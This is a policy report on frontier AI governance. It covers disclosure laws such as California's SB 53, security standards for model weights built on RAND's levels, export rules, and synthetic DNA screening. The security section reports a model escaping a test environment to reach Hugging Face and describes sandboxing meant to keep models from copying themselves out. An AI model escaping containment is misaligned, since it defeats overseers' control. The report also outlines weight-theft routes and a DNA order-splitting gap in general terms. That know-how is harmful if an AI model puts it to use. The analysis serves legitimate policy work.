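| California, SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for most duties; incident reports within 15 days; up to $1 million per violation | The Attorney General, by suing |
| New York, RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Same compute threshold; incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million per violation | A state office that receives filings; the Attorney General |
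| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | One audit a year | Independent auditors |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 10^25 operations for the heavier duties; up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, which can demand documents and access to the model |

The New York penalty figure is for the amended act and comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European ceiling is much higher because it rises with a provider's turnover. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

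### Public, confidential and audited disclosure

The three American laws and the European one require companies to disclose information to different recipients, and much of what a disclosure can achieve depends on who receives it.

Public disclosure lets anyone, including rivals, journalists and former employees, criticize a developer, but it also gives the developer good reasons to leave things out. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

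A confidential report can include details that a public one cannot, such as an unpatched weakness in a model's safeguards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, but officials may share them with other parts of government. Confidential reporting helps only if an official reads the report and has the power to act on it. If nobody does, the public is unlikely to find out. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymized summary of the incident reports each year, which will at least show how many it receives.

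Neither kind of disclosure establishes that a developer has told the truth, though an auditor can try to verify it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the work of AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI's founding paper, which Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance for AI audits and argues that a credible audit depends on deep access to the company.

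METR, an independent research organization, used such access to investigate for 11 weeks how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and presented its findings in November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and the most capable systems involved were models Anthropic had not released.

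Public documents alone could have supported a different conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. But the outside check also had limits, because readers have to trust METR on points they cannot verify. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR acknowledged that the published report lacked some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

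### How disclosure is meant to change conduct

The main developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, as California's legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53. The law adds a penalty for violating those frameworks. A developer that wrote "we will not release a model at this level without these safeguards" in 2024 could delete the commitment when it became inconvenient. Since January 2026, a developer risks a fine if it drops the safeguards while the commitment is still in its published framework.

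An early dispute showed how hard such a promise can be to enforce. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore called for extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group could not sue for the penalty, because only the Attorney General can.

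Ambiguity of this kind helps the developer that wrote the document. If a specific promise creates legal risk, a careful legal department will prefer a vague one. A developer can also rewrite the promise. SB 53 would not stop a developer from weakening its framework if it published the change and its reasons on time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over the past two years all three leading developers retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside rule prevented it. The group campaigns for stricter federal rules, so its description is not neutral.

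Disclosure can also let customers, investors and journalists compare how thoroughly companies test their models, and a company that compares badly may improve its testing to protect its reputation. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly et al., 2025) proposes creating this pressure through investors, using the disclosure standards that already apply in financial markets.

In November 2026 the Trump administration was weighing the same pressure against Chinese AI. It was considering requiring American companies to state on their websites if they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews. Airbnb, for example, uses an Alibaba model in its customer service. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, so the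 requirement would be an attempt to change companies' conduct even though it would forbid nothing. It was not clear whether they would go through formal rulemaking.

Disclosure requirements may change a developer's behavior before anyone reads the report. To summarize the risks of internal use, someone in the company has to collect the results, and a senior person may have to sign a statement that could later prove false. A team that had put off an awkward test may then have to run it. The requirements can also discourage testing. SB 53 requires a summary of any internal-use assessment, so a developer that carries out fewer assessments has less to report. The developer's published framework limits this, because the developer must follow whatever assessment process it has described there.

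### What the evidence shows

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known test of disclosure as a substitute for limits. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants above certain thresholds must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The law doesn't cap releases, but reported releases of the chemicals first listed fell by almost half in little more than a decade.

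Investors seem to have been part of the reason companies cut their toxic emissions. James Hamilton found in 1995 that publicly traded companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation*, a 1997 paper by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

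Critics dispute how much of the reported fall in emissions was real. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40 per cent of the decline in Massachusetts might be due to plants that fell below the reporting threshold and stopped filing. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show matching reductions. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the reports also did not follow the pattern expected of honest data. Plants would also have cut some emissions without disclosure, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

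The inventory probably changed behaviour, but by less than the totals suggest. It also had an advantage over SB 53, because a pound of lead is the same in every factory and a newspaper can therefore list the worst polluters. Catastrophic risk has no comparable unit, and under SB 53 each developer sets its own thresholds.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic about disclosure in general. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that lawmakers choose disclosure because it looks cheap and almost nobody objects to it, but that it fails because it depends on ordinary people reading, understanding and using documents about unfamiliar decisions. Evidence from online shopping supports their claim that people don't read these documents. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to 90 software sellers' websites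 and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

This argument is stronger against consumer paperwork, such as mortgage forms and privacy policies, than against safety frameworks. Hardly anyone will choose a chatbot by reading a company's account of biological risk, but SB 53 doesn't depend on consumers doing so. It may be enough for a few dozen specialists to read the reports, if journalists and officials listen to them. But if those specialists find the reports too vague to use, the argument applies to safety frameworks too.

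Developers were not very open in the year before SB 53 took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the criteria and to the group of companies may explain part of the fall. But scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 each for xAI and Midjourney, a spread too wide for changes in method to explain, which suggests that companies disclose roughly what suits them when they have no legal duty to disclose. The next editions should give some idea of whether SB 53 has changed this, although many of the index's questions, such as those on training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

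The closest study of AI disclosure law is a critique by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They examine rules on training data, chiefly the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they trained on. They identify three gaps:

- The specification gap lies between the stated goal and the information that the law asks for. An author who wants to know whether a model learned from her novel needs to be able to query the training data. AB 2013 tells her only whether the data include copyrighted works.
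- The enforcement gap lies between what the law demands and what anyone makes companies do. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no standard format.
- The impact gap lies between disclosure and any change in what developers do or the public understands.

Nutrition labels, a common model for AI transparency, have a serious enforcement gap. Shen and colleagues report that 48 per cent of products randomly sampled in 1994 had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies later stopped using random sampling to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

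AB 2013 also gives developers little incentive to comply. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a lawsuit that costs far more. Shen and colleagues point out that breaking the disclosure law may therefore be rational.

They ask lawmakers to name a primary enforcement agency, fund it properly and match penalties to the scale of the violation. SB 53 improves on AB 2013 by giving enforcement to the Attorney General. Its penalties are 400 times as high as AB 2013's, but they remain small for the companies it covers. Future budgets will determine whether the state pays for enough expert staff.

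Shen and colleagues offer an institutional analysis with examples. They do not study SB 53 or measure how developers behaved before and after a law. Their findings are good reasons to expect weak compliance, but they don't show that SB 53 has failed.

### Whether officials can use the reports

In California, a state office that normally plans for earthquakes and wildfires now receives summaries of catastrophic risk from AI. Shen and colleagues say that the state's government has little expertise in AI, and the problem extends to the federal government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a proposed federal framework because researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or even a model's cyber capability. It also doubted that officials could quickly define a "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical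 infrastructure, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

One reply is that governments can pay for expertise. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing office, at least $84 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million and adopt transparency rules similar to California's, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But the bill is still a draft, so it provides no money yet, and even with funding CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

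Officials could also rely on outside expertise. Illinois does this by requiring auditors, and California does it to some extent by making the frameworks public. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be lenient to avoid losing a client. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) tries to address this by letting developers choose accredited private verifiers for routine checks while the government assigns other audits.

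Another reply is that officials will not learn to read such reports until they receive some. They also do not need to understand how a model works to notice that a report is months late or that a company has deleted a promise. Judging the quality of a risk assessment takes much more expertise, so the objection still holds there.

### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and companies can invoke it too. The leading case on commercial disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly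 burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted state interests besides preventing deception. Most labels and warnings pass this test easily.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited when the lenient *Zauderer* test applies. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned services provided by the state rather than the centres, and because abortion is a controversial topic. It found that the centres were likely to win their challenge.

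A case closer to AI came in 2024. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The social media company X sued, and a federal appeals court sided with it on that requirement because the reports would have forced companies to take positions on contested subjects.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a similar challenge to AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law compelled its speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was a preliminary decision, which left AB 2013 in force without settling whether it is constitutional.

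SB 53's requirement to disclose a model's release date is easy to defend, because the date is a plain fact. The required summary of catastrophic risk is harder to defend, because it is partly a judgement on a subject over which the president and the heads of several AI companies publicly disagree. California can answer that the developer is describing its own product, against thresholds it chose itself, and need not adopt the state's opinion. A challenger would reply, citing the X case, that the state has chosen the topic and framed it as a catastrophe. The more a law requires facts about what a company did, the safer it is from challenge. Lawmakers therefore face an awkward choice, because the assessments most useful to the public are also the most open to challenge.

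### Disclosure of how AI builds AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in model development. It came while Clayton's Super Intelligence Force was drafting its recommendations.

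Under the group's August blueprint, developers would file confidential reports every quarter and report a material change within four business days. The aim is to keep the government from writing standards for one generation of models while companies use AI to build the next one faster than expected. California's quarterly summaries partly overlap with these reports, but they focus on catastrophic risk from internal use, and a developer could comply without stating how much of its research AI now does.

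It isn't obvious what a company's report on AI R&D automation should measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) warns that the existing data are mostly benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much work companies have automated and don't show whether automation speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research. METR's investigation of Anthropic had the same difficulty. Part of its evidence came from informal polls and interviews, in which staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a company with a legal duty to report would have reasons to choose the more convenient estimate. A useful rule would have to specify the measure, or at least require companies to use the same one every quarter.

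Another proposal in Congress, the AI Systems Transparency Act, would make companies disclose what data their models collect and how they prevent misuse. Two Republican and two Democratic senators proposed it, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. Anthropic's draft bill goes further. It would let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and it would override some state laws, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

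### The five questions applied

California's SB 53 imposes a legal duty on a class of companies. It sets a clear standard for what they must publish and when. The standard for how they build models is weaker because each company writes its own, but once published, it is binding until the company changes it. The Attorney General can seek a fine for a breach. Verification is the weakest part of the law, because the state requires no audit and relies on officials, employees and outside critics to spot false reports. SB 53 is still regulation in the broad sense, though as a state statute it is not a "rule" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

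AB 2013 gets the same result on duty and class but is weaker on the rest, because its standard is vague, it designates no agency, and its penalties are small. New York adds a register, Illinois adds the auditor that California left out, and the EU gives the Commission power to inspect models and impose fines large enough to matter to large companies. The October proposal on AI research imposes no duty yet. If Congress enacted it with a penalty, it would also be regulation, even though the public would never see the reports.

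SB 53 does not prohibit dangerous models. California's legislators wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they did not include a general duty of care in the act.

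## Security standards for models and weights

A security standard sets a minimum level of protection for a model's weights. It may specify the security measures a company must use, specify the attackers those measures must keep out, or require the company to write and follow a plan for choosing its own measures. California requires large developers to describe how they protect their unreleased weights, but sets no minimum level of protection.

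### What needs protection

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model might cost less than half a cent per 750 words of text.

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others, such as an armed break-in, take more organization. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent encryption can still lose its model through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure server. The weights may also be in use in several places at once, including by research teams, in the service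 offered to the public, and on the premises of customers who run their own copies.

Training systems need protection from sabotage as well as theft, because someone who tampers with the training data can change how a model behaves. Test environments also need to prevent the models inside them from escaping. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test environment and gained access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The internal controls in the White House Accord address the danger of such escapes, whereas RAND was concerned with people who steal weights.

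Securing a model's weights does little to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. That person may be a paying customer who never has access to the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Research know-how is even harder to protect, since an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for it.

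### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses the security levels RAND proposed in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and estimated which attacks each group could carry out. They listed the measures a company would need to stop each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
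|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
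| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at level 4 works because weights are large. A frontier model takes up terabytes, while an answer to a user is tiny. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to extract two terabytes, which gives the security team that long to notice. But a popular service sends out many answers, which makes a low limit harder to keep. Experts disagreed sharply about the measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others thought it would be ineffective and do severe harm.

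The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. It also warned that the levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If a law simply required "level 4", inspectors would have to decide which measures were sufficient, a question on which the experts were divided.

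Developers tend to publish lists of measures or targets rather than claim a level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, said that companies don't state their levels publicly and that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. RAND's level 3 covers roughly the same attackers, except that Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework matched dangerous capabilities to RAND levels, up to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Outsiders can't judge from these targets for future models how well Google protects its current ones.

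Some observers had little confidence in these defences in late 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from American companies, though he cited no specific theft. The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, because skilled intruders often stay hidden for years.

### Design, performance and management

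Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long distinguished three ways to regulate a risk. A design standard requires a firm to use a particular measure. A performance standard requires a particular result but allows the firm to choose how to achieve it. A management-based standard requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

| Kind of standard | An example for weights | What the firm decides | How an inspector checks |
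|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security | Little, apart from what the rule omits | Looks for the control |
| Performance | Keep the weights safe from a cybercrime syndicate | Which measures to use | Stages attacks and investigates breaches |
| Management-based | Identify likely attackers, write a security plan and follow it | The measures and, often, the goal | Reads the plan and compares it with practice |

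In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation for AI. They compare it to a leash, which lets a person follow a dog wherever it goes, whereas a guardrail stays in one place. They argue that AI is too varied for fixed prescriptions, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' summary in *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). Coglianese had made the same point earlier in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

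Attackers adapt, so a fixed list of controls for protecting model weights soon becomes outdated. This is a better reason for flexible standards than the variety of ways companies use AI. Those uses range from hiring to drug discovery, but the weights are large files in data centres, and encryption protects one company's files much as it protects another's. RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework may distract a company from its own weak points, and that a company can follow an overly flexible one and still be insecure.

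A performance standard avoids both problems in theory, but compliance is hard to verify. A company with no known thefts may be secure, or it may have been lucky or failed to notice a theft. An inspector can hire a team to stage an attack, but if the attack fails, the inspector learns only that this team failed with the time and money it had. No staged attack can fully reproduce a hostile state's most determined operation.

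Management-based standards are easier to check, but they have the same weakness as the safety frameworks under California's law. A company can comply by writing a modest plan and following it. The standards' effectiveness therefore depends largely on whether an official can reject the plan.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU combines all three kinds of standard. The AI Act says only that cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk, and for its physical infrastructure, must be adequate. The voluntary Code of Practice is more specific. Its security commitments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, work in three steps:

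- The developer sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers that its measures should stop. These must include outside attackers other than states, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects.
- The developer adopts the controls listed in an appendix, each of which comes with an objective. It must, for example, keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights and recheck at least every six months who has access. It must also run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for them to copy themselves out.
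- The developer reports its goal and its measures to the European Commission's AI Office, including how far they align with guidance such as the RAND report.

A developer may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change. This gives inspectors specific things to check and lets a company use a better method if it has one. The goal is looser because the Code doesn't name foreign states as attackers that every developer must plan for. Much therefore depends on which attackers a developer "expects", given its model's capabilities.

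The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. A company that does not follow the Code still has to meet the legal duty another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Code's safety and security chapter might shape expectations for frontier developers worldwide.

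The experts who led the drafting of that chapter worried more about enforcement. They urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to pay technical staff better.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came closest to a general security standard for weights through export law. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

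Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights), to any foreign country. Officials would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power or model capability involved, and the security requirements the recipient had accepted. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes exceptions for approved users and low-risk destinations, provided they met certain security requirements. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the rule did not control models with freely available weights.

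The rule therefore made permission conditional on security. It did much less to protect weights that stayed in the United States, because a developer that never exported its weights did not need a licence, however poor its security was.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect before asking for comments. The comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. Two days earlier, Trump's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, partly because of the regulatory burden on companies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, now lists the rule as defunct.

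In June 2026 the same administration applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models in a letter to the company, so its objection in 2025 can't have been to export controls on models as such.

### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals from 2026 concern foreigners who copy American models. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that extract capabilities from these models, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported an October bill that would have the government advise companies on the problem. Neither measure would place a duty on the companies whose models are copied.

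The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July after the Hugging Face incident, would require companies to build in the ability to slow down or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reported that ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The requirement is mostly a design standard, and it concerns control of a running model rather than theft.

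In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) also lists an American AI Security Act with mandatory requirements, introduced on 18 September, but the article is a short news item and therefore weak evidence of what the bill would do.

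After the November elections, Wiblin suggested that Congress could require companies to fix their vulnerability to weight theft before they trained more powerful models. That would make a security standard a condition for continuing research, which is much stricter than imposing a fine. He thought such a measure might win votes in both parties, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

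### The argument that security is national defence

An administration that promises deregulation could still demand strong security and deny that it was regulating anyone. It could argue that theft of a frontier model by a hostile state threatens the whole country, that defending the country is different from supervising business, and that a security standard wouldn't go against companies' interests because they already want to protect their weights.

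The danger to the country is plausible, and the Biden administration gave it as a reason for the Diffusion Rule. But the Bureau of Industry and Security drew the opposite conclusion about whether to call such measures regulation. It justified the rule by arguing that protecting the country called for "regulation" of how advanced models spread around the world.

Older security rules also suggest that there is no sharp line between defence and regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", the kind of attack that a nuclear power plant must be able to repel, and stages mock assaults on each plant at least once every three years. The operator pays for guards and fences whether or not it thinks an attack is likely. Most people would call this regulation, even though its purpose is to stop terrorists and saboteurs.

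But nuclear law also gives the argument some support. Under a 1967 federal rule, operators need not design nuclear plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968, in a case about reactors planned in Florida, within reach of Cuba. The government kept responsibility for defence against enemy states and regulated much of the rest. By analogy, ordinary regulation would require AI companies to protect against criminals and insiders, while protection against the best state hackers would be largely the government's job.

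The analogy is imperfect, because the armed forces can intercept an aircraft before it reaches a reactor, but they can't easily stop an intruder inside a company's private network. To protect the network, the government has to help the company, take over part of its security or order it to act. Only an order is clearly regulation, while offering intelligence or expert staff could be defence without regulation. RAND expected companies to need some such help to reach level 5.

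Chemical plant security is a closer match for a management-based standard. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for high-risk chemical facilities, and the department issued 18 performance standards the following year. Each facility wrote a security plan. The department approved the plans, inspected the facilities and could impose fines, but it could not reject a plan just because a particular measure was missing. The programme was meant to defend against terrorism, but the duty to comply depended on a statute. Congress let that statute expire in July 2023, and the department lost its power to enforce the standards even though terrorists could still attack chemical plants.

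A developer's interest in protecting its model weights only partly matches the country's. A developer whose weights are stolen loses an investment, but other people suffer most of the harm if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons. A standard is needed because the developer therefore has reason to spend less on security than would be best for the country.

A defence purpose doesn't change what the company has to build, but it can still exempt an agency from notice and comment, which may be justified when a public draft would help attackers.

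### What security costs

The low levels are mostly good practice that any large technology company should follow anyway. RAND said level 4 would require significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency. At level 5, staff may have to repair urgent faults without connecting their usual equipment to the isolated network.

Security standards would hinder researchers most by taking away their access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software could reduce the conflict between security and research by letting many researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. But a company in a close race may still see slower experiments as a more immediate loss than a theft that might never happen.

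Small companies have less revenue to cover the cost of guards, specialized hardware and a round-the-clock security team. The EU Code lets them file less detailed reports but does not exempt them from the security commitment. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, which would extend rules written for the largest developers to much smaller ones unless the Commission changed the threshold.

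The Code's security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download, and it ends for any model once the developer publishes the weights. Both exceptions make sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when anyone can download it or a more capable one. But they also let a developer avoid the security commitment by publishing the weights. The Code limits this with a separate commitment not to release a model whose risks the developer judges unacceptable. A law that contained only a security standard would lack that limit.

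Congress could close the gap by banning the open release of models above some level of capability, but many members also want more open American models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the US economy, and that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance the market demanded. A ban might keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it might also leave American businesses more dependent on Chinese models.

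### The five questions applied

The EU's security requirement passes all five questions. It legally binds all providers of models with systemic risk, and the Commission can check their compliance and fine them. The standard is the least certain part, because the Act requires only "adequate" security and the Code lets each developer set its own goal. The Diffusion Rule would also have passed, with licences as the means of control, but the government withdrew it before companies had to comply. RAND's levels supply only a standard, so a company that falls short of level 3 breaks no law unless a government makes that level mandatory.

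Security standards fit the broad definition of regulation better than disclosure laws do, because they govern the conduct that creates the risk. If a disclosure law requires only an accurate description, a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that its security is poor. Under a security standard, poor security is itself a violation, and an official can order the developer to fix it.

Security standards are harder to enforce than disclosure requirements because compliance is harder to verify. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework, but testing whether its weights are secure requires an inspector with access to its network and enough skill to break in.

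## Biosecurity screening of synthetic DNA orders

A US policy of November 2026 describes in detail how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen their orders, but it places the duty to comply on their customers. Laboratories that receive federal life-science funding will have to buy only from suppliers that screen. A supplier that doesn't want those laboratories as customers can ignore the policy. Screening is therefore harder to classify than disclosure laws or security standards, because the duty falls on the customers of the companies that do the screening.

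### How a supplier screens an order

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four types, so an order is a text file made up of the letters A, C, G and T. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how companies like his handle such an order. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The supplier verifies the customer, for example by confirming that a university or company employs them.
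2. Software compares the sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, it flags the order, and an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use.
4. The supplier ships the DNA or refuses the order. If serious doubts remain, it reports the order to the authorities, such as the FBI.

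Screening rules usually set a length threshold, the shortest stretch of DNA that the software has to check. The 2024 federal framework started with 200 nucleotides, according to *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The 2026 policy sets the threshold at 50. A low threshold matters because laboratories can join short pieces of DNA into longer ones. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that even 50 leaves a gap, since a customer could divide an order among several suppliers. Suppliers can close that gap only by comparing orders, which is difficult because they compete with one another and keep their customers confidential.

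Screening also requires a definition of which sequences are of concern. Early screening looked mainly for sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already controlled. On 13 October 2026, the standard under the 2024 framework was due to change from judging a sequence by what it resembles to judging it by what it does. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on applying the new standard. Function is much harder to judge than resemblance, so suppliers could only guess which sequences officials would consider to be of concern.

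### False positives and the cost of review

Most flagged orders are harmless. Dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so a scientist who orders one of those genes for routine work may trigger a false positive. Unrelated stretches of 50 nucleotides almost never match by chance, because there are about 10^30 (4^50) possible sequences of that length. The 2024 framework reduced false positives by letting suppliers exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

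Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 per cent of them, and an employee spends 30 minutes on each flag. Reviewing the 1,000 flags would take 500 hours, about three months of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, the review would cost $50,000 a year, or 50 cents per order. If a lower length threshold doubled the flag rate, the cost would also double.

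The figures are only illustrative, but the burden would clearly vary between suppliers. Fifty cents hardly matters on a long gene that sells for a hundred dollars or more, but it matters more on a short piece that sells for a few dollars. A supplier with 1,000 orders a year would need only five hours of review, but it would still have to find someone qualified to do it. Reviewers would also have to stay attentive through many false alarms. If one of the 100,000 orders were really dangerous and the software flagged it, the other 999 flags would be harmless.

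### Why AI enters the matter

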